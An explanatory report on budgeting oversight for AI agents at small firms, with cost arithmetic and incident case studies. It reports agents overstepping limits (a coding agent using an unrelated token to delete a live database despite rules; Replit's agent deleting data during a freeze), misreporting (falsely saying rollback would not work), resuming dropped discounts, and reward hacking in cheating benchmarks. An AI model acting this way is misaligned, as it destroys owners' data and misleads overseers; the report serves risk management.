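# How much should a small firm spend on overseeing autonomous AI agents?

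## What a small firm is deciding when it puts an AI agent to work

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as editing records or paying bills, without a person directing each step. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that an agent can plan and adapt over a long sequence of actions, with people supervising it only occasionally. A firm that uses an agent will sometimes have to pay for the agent's mistakes. It can reduce that expense through oversight, which is everything it does to prevent, catch or limit those mistakes, but oversight also costs money. The owner has to decide how much oversight to pay for, and whether the agent is still worth using with that cost included.

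When a customer emails to ask for a refund, a chatbot would draft a reply and leave the rest to staff. An agent reads the email, looks up the order, checks the date against the refund policy, instructs the payment provider to send the money, writes to the customer and corrects the stock record. The AI model inside the agent chooses each action based on the result of the previous one. If the agent picks the wrong order, the refund, the message and the stock record will all be wrong too, and nobody at the firm may have looked at any of them.

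Work of this kind is common in small offices. In the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026), Texas executives surveyed in May said AI had taken over tasks including order processing, accounts payable and customer follow-up. One professional-services firm had built an agent for customer support.

### How many small firms use agents

Official statistics mostly count AI of every kind, so a firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts the same as one whose agent pays suppliers. On that broad measure, small firms trail large ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that fewer than 20% of American firms with four or fewer employees used AI, against 37% of firms with at least 250. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use rose among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's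 *AI adoption by firm size* charts the same survey to August 9, when roughly a fifth of the smallest firms were using AI. In Canada, the share was 19.9% among businesses with one to four employees, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 28% of firms with up to nine staff were using AI in June 2026.

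*Key insights from the 2025 Small Business Credit Survey* (Martin, 2026) reports a higher figure, with just under half of small American employers using AI in some capacity in the autumn of 2025. The survey counts any firm with fewer than 500 employees as small, and the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) cautions that the sample is not random.

Most of this AI use does not involve agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 66% of American firms with AI use it only to help people with their tasks. The only official count of agent use comes from *AI Adoption Research*, a survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In early 2025, 16% of firms with at least five employees used AI and 7% of those used agents, or about 1% of all such firms. Few of the businesses interviewed knew the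 term "agentic AI", so the count may be too high or too low.

Two newer surveys asked about automated decisions, though not about agents by name. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found that 5% of AI-using businesses had tools that make decisions automatically without human involvement, ranging from 5% of sole traders to 8% of large companies. Statistics Canada found that 13.7% of AI-using businesses had AI-based decision systems in spring 2026, up from 5.7% a year earlier. AI use also grew, so the share of all Canadian businesses with such a system rose from about 0.7% to about 2.6%. Neither survey measures agent use exactly, because a system that flags suspicious invoices is not necessarily an agent, and an agent whose payments a person approves might not count as deciding without human involvement. A reasonable guess is that a few per cent of small firms were using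 agents in the middle of 2026, and the share is probably higher now.

Adoption is much higher among technology companies. *Canadian firms slow to employ AI agents, survey shows* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that 44% of executives at large and growing Canadian software companies said their companies had adopted agents. This figure does not indicate how common agents are among businesses such as plumbing wholesalers.

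### Four kinds of oversight

A **limit** is a technical restriction on what the agent can do or damage, such as narrow permissions, a spending cap or a backup that the agent cannot reach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) separates control over the data an agent may read from control over the tools it may use and the actions it may take. This separation is useful to a small firm because an agent that answers customers needs permission to read the order history but not to delete it.

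A **check** is a review of a proposed action, by a person or by software, before it takes effect. **Monitoring** means recording and examining what the agent does, either as it works or afterwards. A check can stop a payment to the wrong supplier, while monitoring can only help the firm notice the mistake sooner and ask for its money back.

**Governance** covers the rules, records, assigned responsibility, audits and certification for the agent. It includes a written statement of who may widen the agent's permissions and who is responsible for the agent when the owner is away.

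Many firms already check AI output by habit. In the DSIT survey, 67% of AI-using firms reported significant human input or checking and only 2% reported none, although few of those interviewed had a set procedure. The person who had asked for a piece of text usually read it over before using it. That habit is hard to apply to an agent that takes 50,000 actions a year, about 200 every working day, because nobody asked for each action individually. One firm in the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) used AI for its accounts payable and receivable and deliberately kept a person in the process.

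Some of these costs grow with the number of actions. A person might spend a minute reading each proposed refund, and a software check that calls a second AI model usually carries a small charge per call. Other costs are fixed. Setting up the permissions, arranging the separate backup, writing the rules or hiring the auditor costs about the same for 50,000 actions as for five million. Limits and governance are mostly fixed costs, while human checks are mostly per-action costs. Monitoring is a mixture, because a firm sets up its log once but keeps paying for the hours someone spends reading it.

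Fixed costs weigh more on a small firm. A $10,000 audit is 0.5% of revenue for a business that turns over $2 million and 0.005% for one that turns over $200 million. Consistent with this, Statistics Canada found that larger AI-using businesses were more likely to use outside consultants or vendors (30.2% of those with at least 100 employees, against 10.7% of those with one to four) and to train existing staff (68.1% against 24.0%). Part of the gap reflects headcount rather than cost, since a firm with a hundred employees is more likely to have somebody who needs training.

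A small firm can avoid some of the fixed cost of oversight by buying ready-made limits on its agent, such as a spending cap, because the vendor spreads the cost of building them over all its customers. In the DSIT survey, 65% of firms with agents had bought external or ready-to-use systems, though only 59 firms answered that question.

### Expected loss and tail risk

Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, summed over all possible losses in a year. For a class of similar actions it comes to:

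*expected loss = number of actions × share that go wrong × cost of each mistake*

Expected loss is a long-run average. A firm with a 2% yearly chance of losing $400,000 has an expected loss of $8,000 a year, but it will most likely lose nothing for decades and then lose $400,000 in a single year.

Tail risk is the risk of rare losses far larger than the typical one. Expected loss includes these losses but doesn't show how they are spread over time. A business that loses $8,000 every year has the same expected loss as the firm above but no tail risk, so its owner can budget for the loss.

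### The example firm

An invented firm makes the arithmetic concrete. Every input in the two tables is an assumption, not a survey result.

| The example firm (assumptions) | |
|---|---|
| Staff | 12 |
| Revenue per year | $2,000,000 |
| Profit per year | $150,000 |
| Cash | $120,000 |
| Resale value besides the cash | $600,000 |
| What the agent brings in per year, before losses and oversight | $80,000 |
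| Actions the agent takes per year | 50,000 |

The agent's actions fall into three classes. Class A covers reversible actions, such as filing an invoice or updating an address, where the only loss from a mistake is the time someone spends finding and fixing it. Class B covers orders, refunds and promises to customers. Class C covers irreversible or bulk actions, such as paying a batch of suppliers or deleting old records, which the agent takes about once a week.

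| Class (assumptions) | Actions per year | Share wrong | Cost of each mistake | Mistakes per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reversible actions | 47,500 | 0.2% | $40 | 95 | $3,800 |
| B: orders, refunds, promises | 2,450 | 0.4% | $1,500 | 9.8 | $14,700 |
| C: irreversible or bulk actions | 50 | 0.04% | $400,000 | 0.02 | $8,000 |
| All | 50,000 | | | about 105 | $26,500 |

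Staff at this firm would mostly notice class A mistakes, which are about nine in ten of the total but account for only 14% of the expected loss. Class C is one action in a thousand and accounts for 30% of the expected loss. The expected loss per action is 8 cents in class A, $6 in class B and $160 in class C, so a check that would be far too expensive for an address change may be worth its cost for a batch payment.

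The total of $26,500 is also a poor description of any actual year. The chance of at least one class C mistake in a year is about 2%. The firm loses about $18,500 on average in a year without one, but about $418,500 in a year with one, which is a fifth of its revenue and nearly three years' profit.

### The basic rule

The basic rule is to add a control as long as it cuts expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose that software for checking customer orders and refunds costs $3,000 a year and stops half the mistakes in class B. It cuts expected loss by $7,350, so the firm saves $4,350 after paying for the software.

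The owner has to calculate the saving with the firm's other controls already in place. If an existing check stops 80% of class B mistakes, only $2,940 of expected loss remains. Software that prevents half of that loss saves $1,470, so it is no longer worth buying at $3,000. Vendors quote the larger saving, which ignores the firm's other controls. Two products that are each worth buying alone may also not be worth buying together.

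The rule also caps spending. Perfect oversight would save the example firm at most $26,500 a year in expected losses, or 53 cents per action. If staff time costs $40 an hour, 53 cents pays for about 48 seconds. Having a person spend a full minute reviewing every action would cost about $33,000 a year, which is more than the firm could expect to save even if that person caught every mistake.

Then comes the comparison with not deploying the agent at all:

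*net value = what the agent brings in − remaining expected loss − cost of oversight*

With no oversight, the example firm's agent is worth $80,000 − $26,500 = $53,500 a year. With the order-checking software, it is worth $57,850. An owner who only tests each control separately, without calculating this total, can end up keeping an agent that is expected to lose money. If the agent brought in only $20,000, the software would still save more than it cost, but the remaining expected loss of $19,150 plus the $3,000 for the software would exceed what the agent earned, so the firm should switch the agent off. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. The machine lost money, so as a business it failed this comparison even before paying for oversight.

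The comparison is valid only if the $80,000 is the gain over the next-best way of doing the work, which may be a part-time clerk or ordinary software. Owners should probably be as sceptical of this number as of the estimated losses. In the DSIT survey, 56% of AI-using firms reported higher overall productivity among their employees, but 77% had seen no change in revenue.

### Where the rule falls short

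The rule is only a start, because an owner rarely knows the numbers that go into it. Someone who approves 200 actions a day will approve some wrong ones, so a firm that assumes a perfect reviewer overstates what the review saves. The firm also won't see every mistake that gets past the reviewer. A customer who was charged too little may never mention it, which would make an error rate based on complaints too low.

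The probabilities are largely guesses, especially for rare events. A rate of 0.04% in class C means one mistake in 2,500 such actions, so at 50 actions a year the firm would wait fifty years, on average, to see one. If the true rate were ten times as high, the firm would still have an 82% chance of seeing no class C mistake in the first year, but its expected loss from that class would be $80,000 a year, equal to what the agent brings in. Outside research fills this gap only slowly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence on AI risks as slow to emerge and difficult to assess.

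Finally, some losses end the firm. Expected loss treats a 2% chance of losing $400,000 as equal to a certain bill for $8,000. The example firm can pay the $8,000, but its $120,000 in cash would not cover a $400,000 loss. If it cannot raise the other $280,000 in time, the owner may also lose the business, which has a resale value of $600,000.

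## What an agent's mistake can cost a small firm

The example firm's losses, $400,000 in class C and less in classes A and B, are assumptions. An owner can replace them with estimates by listing what the agent could do, describing the worst plausible result of each action and adding up what that result would cost. Firms rarely publish the full cost of an agent's mistake, so these estimates must rely on a few well-documented incidents and on data about cyber losses, which are only partly comparable.

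### Pricing the worst plausible result

The list should cover everything the agent is able to do, which is often more than its job requires. If the login that lets an agent look up orders also lets it change prices, price changes belong on the list. A firm can draw up the list by going through every account, password and software key the agent can reach, including any saved in files on the same computer, and writing down what each one permits.

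A result is plausible if the agent could cause it with one wrong action, using the access it has today. For example, losing the customer list is plausible if the agent has a login that can delete it, even though nobody would ask it to.

Three questions then settle most of the price. *Can the action be undone?* A clerk can correct an address in a minute, but a payment comes back only if the recipient returns it, and deleted records come back only from a copy that the deletion did not reach. *How many records or customers does it reach?* A wrong address affects one customer, while a wrong price affects everyone who buys. *How soon would anyone notice?* Some mistakes keep costing money every day until somebody does. For the example firm the answers might look like this:

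| Action (assumptions) | Can it be undone? | Reach | When someone notices | Worst plausible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File an invoice under the wrong supplier | Yes | One record | Month end | $160 |
| Promise a customer the wrong price | Only if the customer agrees | One customer | When the invoice goes out | $5,000 |
| Halve every price in the order system | Yes, except for orders already shipped | Every buyer | After three days | $12,000 |
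| Pay a batch of suppliers wrongly | Only if the recipients pay it back | All the firm's cash | Next bank statement | $120,000 |
| Delete all customer and order records | Only from a separate copy | Every customer | Within hours | $400,000 |

The $160 is four hours of searching at $40 an hour. The firm sells $8,000 of goods and services on an average working day, so three days at half price cost it $12,000. That mistake takes a minute to reverse but costs more than most class B mistakes, so an owner should not put an action in class A just because it is reversible. A wrong batch payment can't cost more than the $120,000 in the bank unless the firm has an overdraft.

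The deletion takes longer to price because most of its cost arises outside the computer system. Here is one way to reach $400,000, on the further assumption that 60 cents of each dollar of sales is left after the costs that rise and fall with sales:

| Losing all customer and order records (assumptions) | Cost |
|---|---|
| Recovery work: 1,300 staff hours at $40, plus $20,000 for specialists | $72,000 |
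| Lost sales: 10 working days at $8,000, times 60% | $48,000 |
| Refunds and credits to customers | $40,000 |
| Claims and legal fees | $90,000 |
| Lost customers: $250,000 of yearly sales gone for one year, times 60% | $150,000 |
| Total | $400,000 |

The estimate counts only 60% of the revenue from lost sales because the firm does not pay for goods it never sells. If a customer just places an order a week later, the sale isn't lost. The owner also has to avoid counting the same dollar twice, for example by entering a cancelled order as both a lost sale and a refund. Staff hours count only if they displace other useful work or the firm pays overtime for them.

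Lost customers are the largest and least certain item. The table assumes the firm loses customers who bring in an eighth of its revenue. The total would be $325,000 if half as many left and $550,000 if twice as many did.

The cost depends far more on whether the firm can undo the deletion than on any of these items. With a working backup from the night before, the firm might lose one day's sales ($4,800) and spend 100 hours re-entering orders and apologising ($4,000), a total of $8,800. Without the backup, the same deletion costs about 45 times as much. If nobody has ever tried to restore the backup, the expected cost is somewhere in between, and a cautious owner would estimate it as if there were no backup.

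These are the worst plausible costs, but the expected-loss formula uses the average cost of a mistake in each class. In class B, mistakes can average $1,500 even if one occasionally costs $12,000. In class C, the example firm uses the worst figure for every mistake, so its error rate of 0.04% is best read as counting only mistakes this bad.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. An AI agent deleted the company's live database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

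The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software that customers do not use. A credential it needed did not match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

To do that, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete stored data. A token with narrower permissions would have stopped the agent at this point.

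The agent then sent Railway a single command to delete the volume. It had guessed that the volume belonged only to the test version, but the live database was on it. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The backups that PocketOS relied on were in the same volume, so they were deleted too. PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive commands, but they did not prevent this one.

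The most recent copy Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars that the system no longer had any record of. Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Clients who had signed up in the previous three months were still being billed, but their accounts no longer existed in the restored database, and Crane expected this to take weeks to sort out. He also contacted a lawyer.

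PocketOS was not offline for all of the 30 hours of chaos that Leib (2026) describes in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. In Crane's post, the 30 hours are how long he had waited for Railway to say whether it could recover the data, and by then his clients were already working from the old copy, which had large gaps.

On the Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware reported that the restoration was apparently complete. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said it took 30 minutes after they connected. Most of the delay was therefore spent reaching somebody who could help, even though Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion. Crane's post about it had drawn more than 6.8 million views by the following Wednesday. A small wholesaler with the same problem could not count on that much attention.

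Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token with access to the whole account and that its command deleted the volume at once. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but the route the agent used had no such delay until Railway added one that week.

Crane believed that the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made them look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. The best copy Crane could see was three months old, though a better one existed all along. Crane also wrote that Railway offered no narrower kind of token, while Abdelwahab lists several and concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Crane was writing in the middle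 of the crisis, and Abdelwahab works for the company Crane blamed, but they agree that the data came back.

Other Railway customers had less reason to expect their data back. The support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) concerns a volume lost on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee told the customer that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS recovery, a children's science education business in Canada asked for the same help in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The business had erased the contents of its database, and was told that its case was very different because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume.

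An owner estimating the cost of a similar mistake should therefore assume that the last three months of records are permanently lost. PocketOS has not published a dollar cost, but the weekend involved recovery work, billing corrections and legal advice, and it gave clients a reason to leave. These are most of the items in the $400,000 table.

### Other deletions, with and without a recovery

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit that writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a period when Lemkin had forbidden any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit later began automatically separating test databases from live ones, which would have kept the agent away from these records.

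The agent wrongly told Lemkin that rolling back to an earlier version would not work, and he recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback that covers database changes. A less persistent owner could have paid staff for weeks to rebuild records that a rollback could have easily restored. After a deletion, it is worth asking the provider what it can restore before believing the agent or paying for expensive repairs.

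The case of Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online courses in data engineering, is closer to that of a very small firm, and he has published more of the details. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how he used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in February 2026 to set up a second website. The agent advised him to keep the site separate from his course platform, but he overruled it and put both on the same infrastructure to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

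Grigorev managed both sites with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a file listing what exists. He had left that file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform acted as if the infrastructure didn't exist and began to create duplicates, which Grigorev told the agent to remove. While the agent was removing them, he copied the file over from his old computer. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, so Terraform's list now described the real course platform. The agent then proposed deleting everything on the list in one step, because that would be simpler, and Grigorev let it.

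The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and course rankings. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. The nightly backups were lost as well, because Amazon's cloud service deletes them together with the database. Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Amazon's staff found a copy that he could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. By then he had begun planning how to rescue the course in progress, and he expected to lose the records of older courses permanently.

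Fortune (2026) reported the same deletion and recovery. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev blames himself rather than the agent and says he was running it in a mode that skips permission requests. The visible harm was small: a day offline, a lost night and a larger cloud bill. He now keeps a backup that no Terraform command can delete.

In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covered the loss of a finished season of *The Challenge*, a Swedish television production. The backup system had failed, so the producers have to cut the whole season again from the raw footage, and months of editing have to be paid for twice. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted the season, but the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor".

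Crane, Lemkin and Grigorev all recovered their data from a copy they had not known about or had been told they could not use. Three recoveries in four cases is not a reliable estimate of the recovery rate, since four cases are far too few and they became known because they made good stories. A firm that loses its records and closes may never write about it, and a firm that restores last night's backup probably won't either.

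### Losses that build up slowly

A deletion is obvious within hours, but other mistakes are small each time and become expensive only because the agent repeats them. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes an agent that got into a loop and reviewed the same data repeatedly while he was travelling. OpenAI charged him $5 each time his credit ran out, on some days more than 20 times. He had set no limit on these automatic charges, and had spent just under $500 by the time he noticed. He asked for a refund but did not get one. The chief executive of Maxio, a software company in Atlanta, told Fortune (2026) that his agent had used up $1,000 in a weekend.

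Those sums are trivial compared with $400,000, but they stayed small only because someone checked the bill in time. InfoQ (2026) notes that Amazon's cloud service logs an action within minutes, while the charge appears in the billing data a day later. A firm that watches only its spending will therefore learn of a runaway agent a day later than a firm that watches the log.

Wrong orders and discounts build up in the same way. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, according to the Shop Association. In the office-shop experiment from the previous section, Anthropic found that the agent kept offering a 25% discount to the company's employees,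 who were nearly all of its customers. When someone questioned this, the agent said it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Both shops were experiments whose owners were prepared to lose money, but an agent in an ordinary shop could keep making the same mistakes for as long as the owner trusted it.

The price of such a mistake is easy to work out:

*cumulative loss = loss per day × days until someone stops it*

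Suppose the example firm's agent wrongly gives 25% off on a fifth of all sales. On sales of $8,000 a day, the firm loses $400 a day. If someone notices the next day, the mistake costs $400. If the bookkeeper finds it after a month of 21 working days, it costs $8,400. If nobody finds it for a year, it costs $100,000, two-thirds of the firm's annual profit, even though no single order looks alarming.

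A faulty discount rule is one error with hundreds of consequences, unlike the class B mistakes in the example firm's table, which are separate errors costing about $1,500 each. An owner should count it as a single event and enter the total loss.

### Evidence from cyber incidents

No large dataset covers losses from AI agents. The nearest is the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which draws on more than 150,000 publicly known security incidents. Its definition of an incident includes accidents and system failures as well as attacks, so a database lost through an agent's mistake would count. The table shows the study's loss figures. One in twenty recorded losses exceeded $9.1 million (the 95th percentile).

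| Group | Median loss | Severe loss |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with revenue under $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million (95th percentile) |
| All firms, latest estimate, as a share of revenue | 0.65% | 117% (95th percentile) |
| Ransomware, latest estimate | $3.2 million | $27.6 million (90th percentile) |
| Intrusion into systems, latest estimate | $1.3 million | $7.4 million (90th percentile) |
| Accidental disclosure or insider misuse, latest estimate | $6,900 | $1.6 million (90th percentile) |

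The top two rows imply very different losses for a firm with $2 million in revenue. The median of $357,000 would be 18% of its revenue, while 0.65% of its revenue is $13,000. Much of the gap is because the percentage covers firms of every size, and losses grow far more slowly than revenue. Firms with more than $10 billion in revenue have a median loss of $2.2 million, about six times that of firms under $100 million, although they are at least a hundred times as large. A percentage based on all firms therefore tends to be too low for a very small one.

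The dollar figure has the opposite fault. It describes losses that became public through lawsuits, company filings or disclosure rules, and a small firm's cheap mistakes seldom do. Most incidents in the data have no loss figure, and Cyentia considers its record more complete for major incidents than for minor ones. The way incidents are found can greatly change the result. Among 2024 losses that Cyentia found through media coverage, the median was $28.5 million, compared with $950,000 in its main dataset for the same year. The best-known agent incidents also come from the media, so they are probably worse than average too.

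Attackers cause many of the most expensive losses. A ransomware gang encrypts a firm's data, demands money to release it, and has every reason to do as much damage as it can. An agent that deletes the wrong records has no such motive, but the firm may lose just as much trade during the days it is without them. The row for accidental disclosure and insider misuse is probably closer to an agent's ordinary mistakes, because it covers data that staff left exposed and access that insiders abused. The median loss in that row is much smaller, at $6,900, but one in ten exceeded $1.6 million, which is more than 200 times the median and could ruin a small firm.

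Cyentia's figures also usually leave out indirect costs, such as damage to a firm's reputation, and mostly cover direct ones such as repairs, lost revenue and legal settlements. A fair comparison therefore excludes the $150,000 for lost customers from the example firm's $400,000. The remaining $250,000 is somewhat below the median for firms under $100 million and a small fraction of the 95th percentile.

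Compared with recorded cyber losses, $400,000 is not an extreme estimate for class C. It is reasonable for a deletion that reaches every customer and leaves no usable copy, but very pessimistic for a typical deletion, since Lemkin and Grigorev lost far less. An owner who has tested a separate backup can justify a much lower estimate.

The amount that class C mistakes add to the yearly expected loss is proportional to the loss assumed for each one. If the yearly chance of such a mistake stays at 2%, a loss of $100,000 would add $2,000 instead of $8,000, and a loss of $1.6 million would add $32,000, or 40% of what the agent brings in. An owner who assumes a loss that large should also assume a lower probability, because fewer mistakes are that bad.

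## Estimating how often serious mistakes happen

The example firm's error rates are also assumptions. An owner can check the rates for classes A and B by counting mistakes, provided somebody notices them. A year of use should produce about 95 in class A and 10 in class B. A firm that counts 10 class B mistakes could have a true average of anywhere from about 5 to 18 a year, which puts the expected loss for that class between about $7,000 and $28,000. An owner can still plan with a range that wide. In class C the count will almost certainly be zero, which is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

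### The rule of three

Suppose every action has the same probability *p* of going wrong, and no action's result affects another's. The chance of *n* clean actions in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run would be unlikely if *p* were high, so it counts against high values of *p*. Statisticians usually rule out any value that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies:

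*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

This is the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For the example firm's class C actions, it gives:

| Clean class C actions | Years at 50 a year | Upper bound on the failure rate | Yearly expected loss at that rate |
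|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 6% | $1,200,000 |
| 250 | 5 | 1.2% | $240,000 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.6% | $120,000 |
| 7,500 | 150 | 0.04% | $8,000 |

The $1.2 million annual loss in the first row is implausible for this firm, but one year without a serious mistake isn't enough to rule it out. Showing that the rate is below the assumed 0.04% would take 7,500 actions without a serious mistake, which would take the firm 150 years.

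A single mistake increases the number of actions needed to show that the failure rate is low enough. In tests of a simulated robot, *CORE-RL* (2026) requires 45 trials if none fails and 77 if one does to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. For class C, at 95% confidence, one mistake would raise the number of actions needed from 7,500 to about 11,900.

The rule also assumes that the agent and its work stay the same. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that old logs stop being representative if a supplier changes, without notice, a tool or the model behind an unchanged name. The change may be an improvement. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic workplace tests. The firm still has to start counting again after any such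 change, and few agents will stay unchanged for even one year, let alone 150.

### Evidence from outside the firm

**Incident databases** collect reports of harm involving AI. The AI Incident Database, which anyone can contribute to, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). These reports help identify what can go wrong, but they don't give a rate, because nobody counts the agents that ran without trouble. Twenty reported deletions would mean a rate of 0.2% if 10,000 firms used such agents and 0.002% if a million did.

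Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of AI incidents depends on how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. A rising count could reflect an increase in any of these. News-based databases also over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English, so gradual losses from wrong discounts would rarely appear. These databases therefore undercount incidents, and the typical incident they record is worse than the average mistake.

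The entries can also be wrong about severity. The AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has an entry titled *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The entry's AI-generated summary describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but PocketOS was not offline for all of that time and got its data back.

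Published reliability tests count successes as well as failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general office-assistant tasks, such as web research and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks, including refunds and cancellations. The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random.

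Over those 24 months the agents became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Agents that could complete a task often failed it on another attempt. The study measures this consistency by averaging (2s − 1)² over the tasks, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, but only 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. So an owner who watches an agent handle one refund correctly learns little about how it will handle the next one.

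The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones. Severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which gives the example firm a reason to watch the amounts in class B closely.

The study is too small to establish the rate for class C. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 runs, so even a perfect score would give an upper bound of 2.3%. The true bound is higher because repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent. Counting each task once gives a bound of about 11%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a developer's reported failure rate of 0% doesn't establish that there were no failures unless the developer also gives the number of trials and explains the rounding.

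Tests can overestimate or underestimate how often serious mistakes happen. Rabanser and colleagues used one software set-up for each group of tasks and an AI model to judge violations, and a firm's own set-up may do better or worse. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which could make test results too favourable.

**Tests designed to elicit bad behavior** give much higher rates. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. One part measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes a check without doing the task. For example, an office agent told to clear a list of unmatched invoices might mark them as matched without matching them.

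OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate across 25 scenarios, 0.8%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

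These are rates per temptation, so an owner can't apply them to every action. The conversion is:

*cheating per year = number of actions × share that offer a temptation × rate in the test*

If one in a hundred of the example firm's 50,000 actions offered such a shortcut, there would be 500 chances to cheat each year. A cheating rate of 0.8% would mean 4 cases, and 62.8% would mean 314. The one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess, and most of these cases might be cheap to fix.

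The rate also depends heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 has an 11% chance of cheating on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. That is nearly three times Gray Swan's figure. Grok scored 78% and Gemini 75%, so these two model families did far worse than Anthropic's on both tests. An owner can reasonably use such tests to avoid the worst models, but not to fill in the error rates in the example firm's table.

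### Evidence a firm can collect itself

In a **rehearsal**, the agent works on a copy of the firm's systems, with a copied database and a test payment account that moves no money. The copy must not contain working passwords for the real systems. The owner can then give the agent last quarter's tasks and compare its actions with what staff did.

Rehearsals match the firm's real work better than any published test, but the rule of three still applies, so 300 clean runs show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. If each run costs $2 in AI charges and staff time, the 7,500 runs needed for class C would cost $15,000, nearly twice the yearly expected loss they are meant to measure. The runs would also have to use different tasks, since repeating one easy payment 7,500 times would show very little.

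It is cheaper to test an agent in situations where a dangerous one would probably fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example in which a dangerous agent would fail a test 90% of the time and a safe one 10%. A single pass then divides the odds that the agent is dangerous by nine. It would take about 4,400 answers without a failure to get equally strong evidence from ordinary test questions that a dangerous agent fails 0.1% of the time and a safe one 0.05%.

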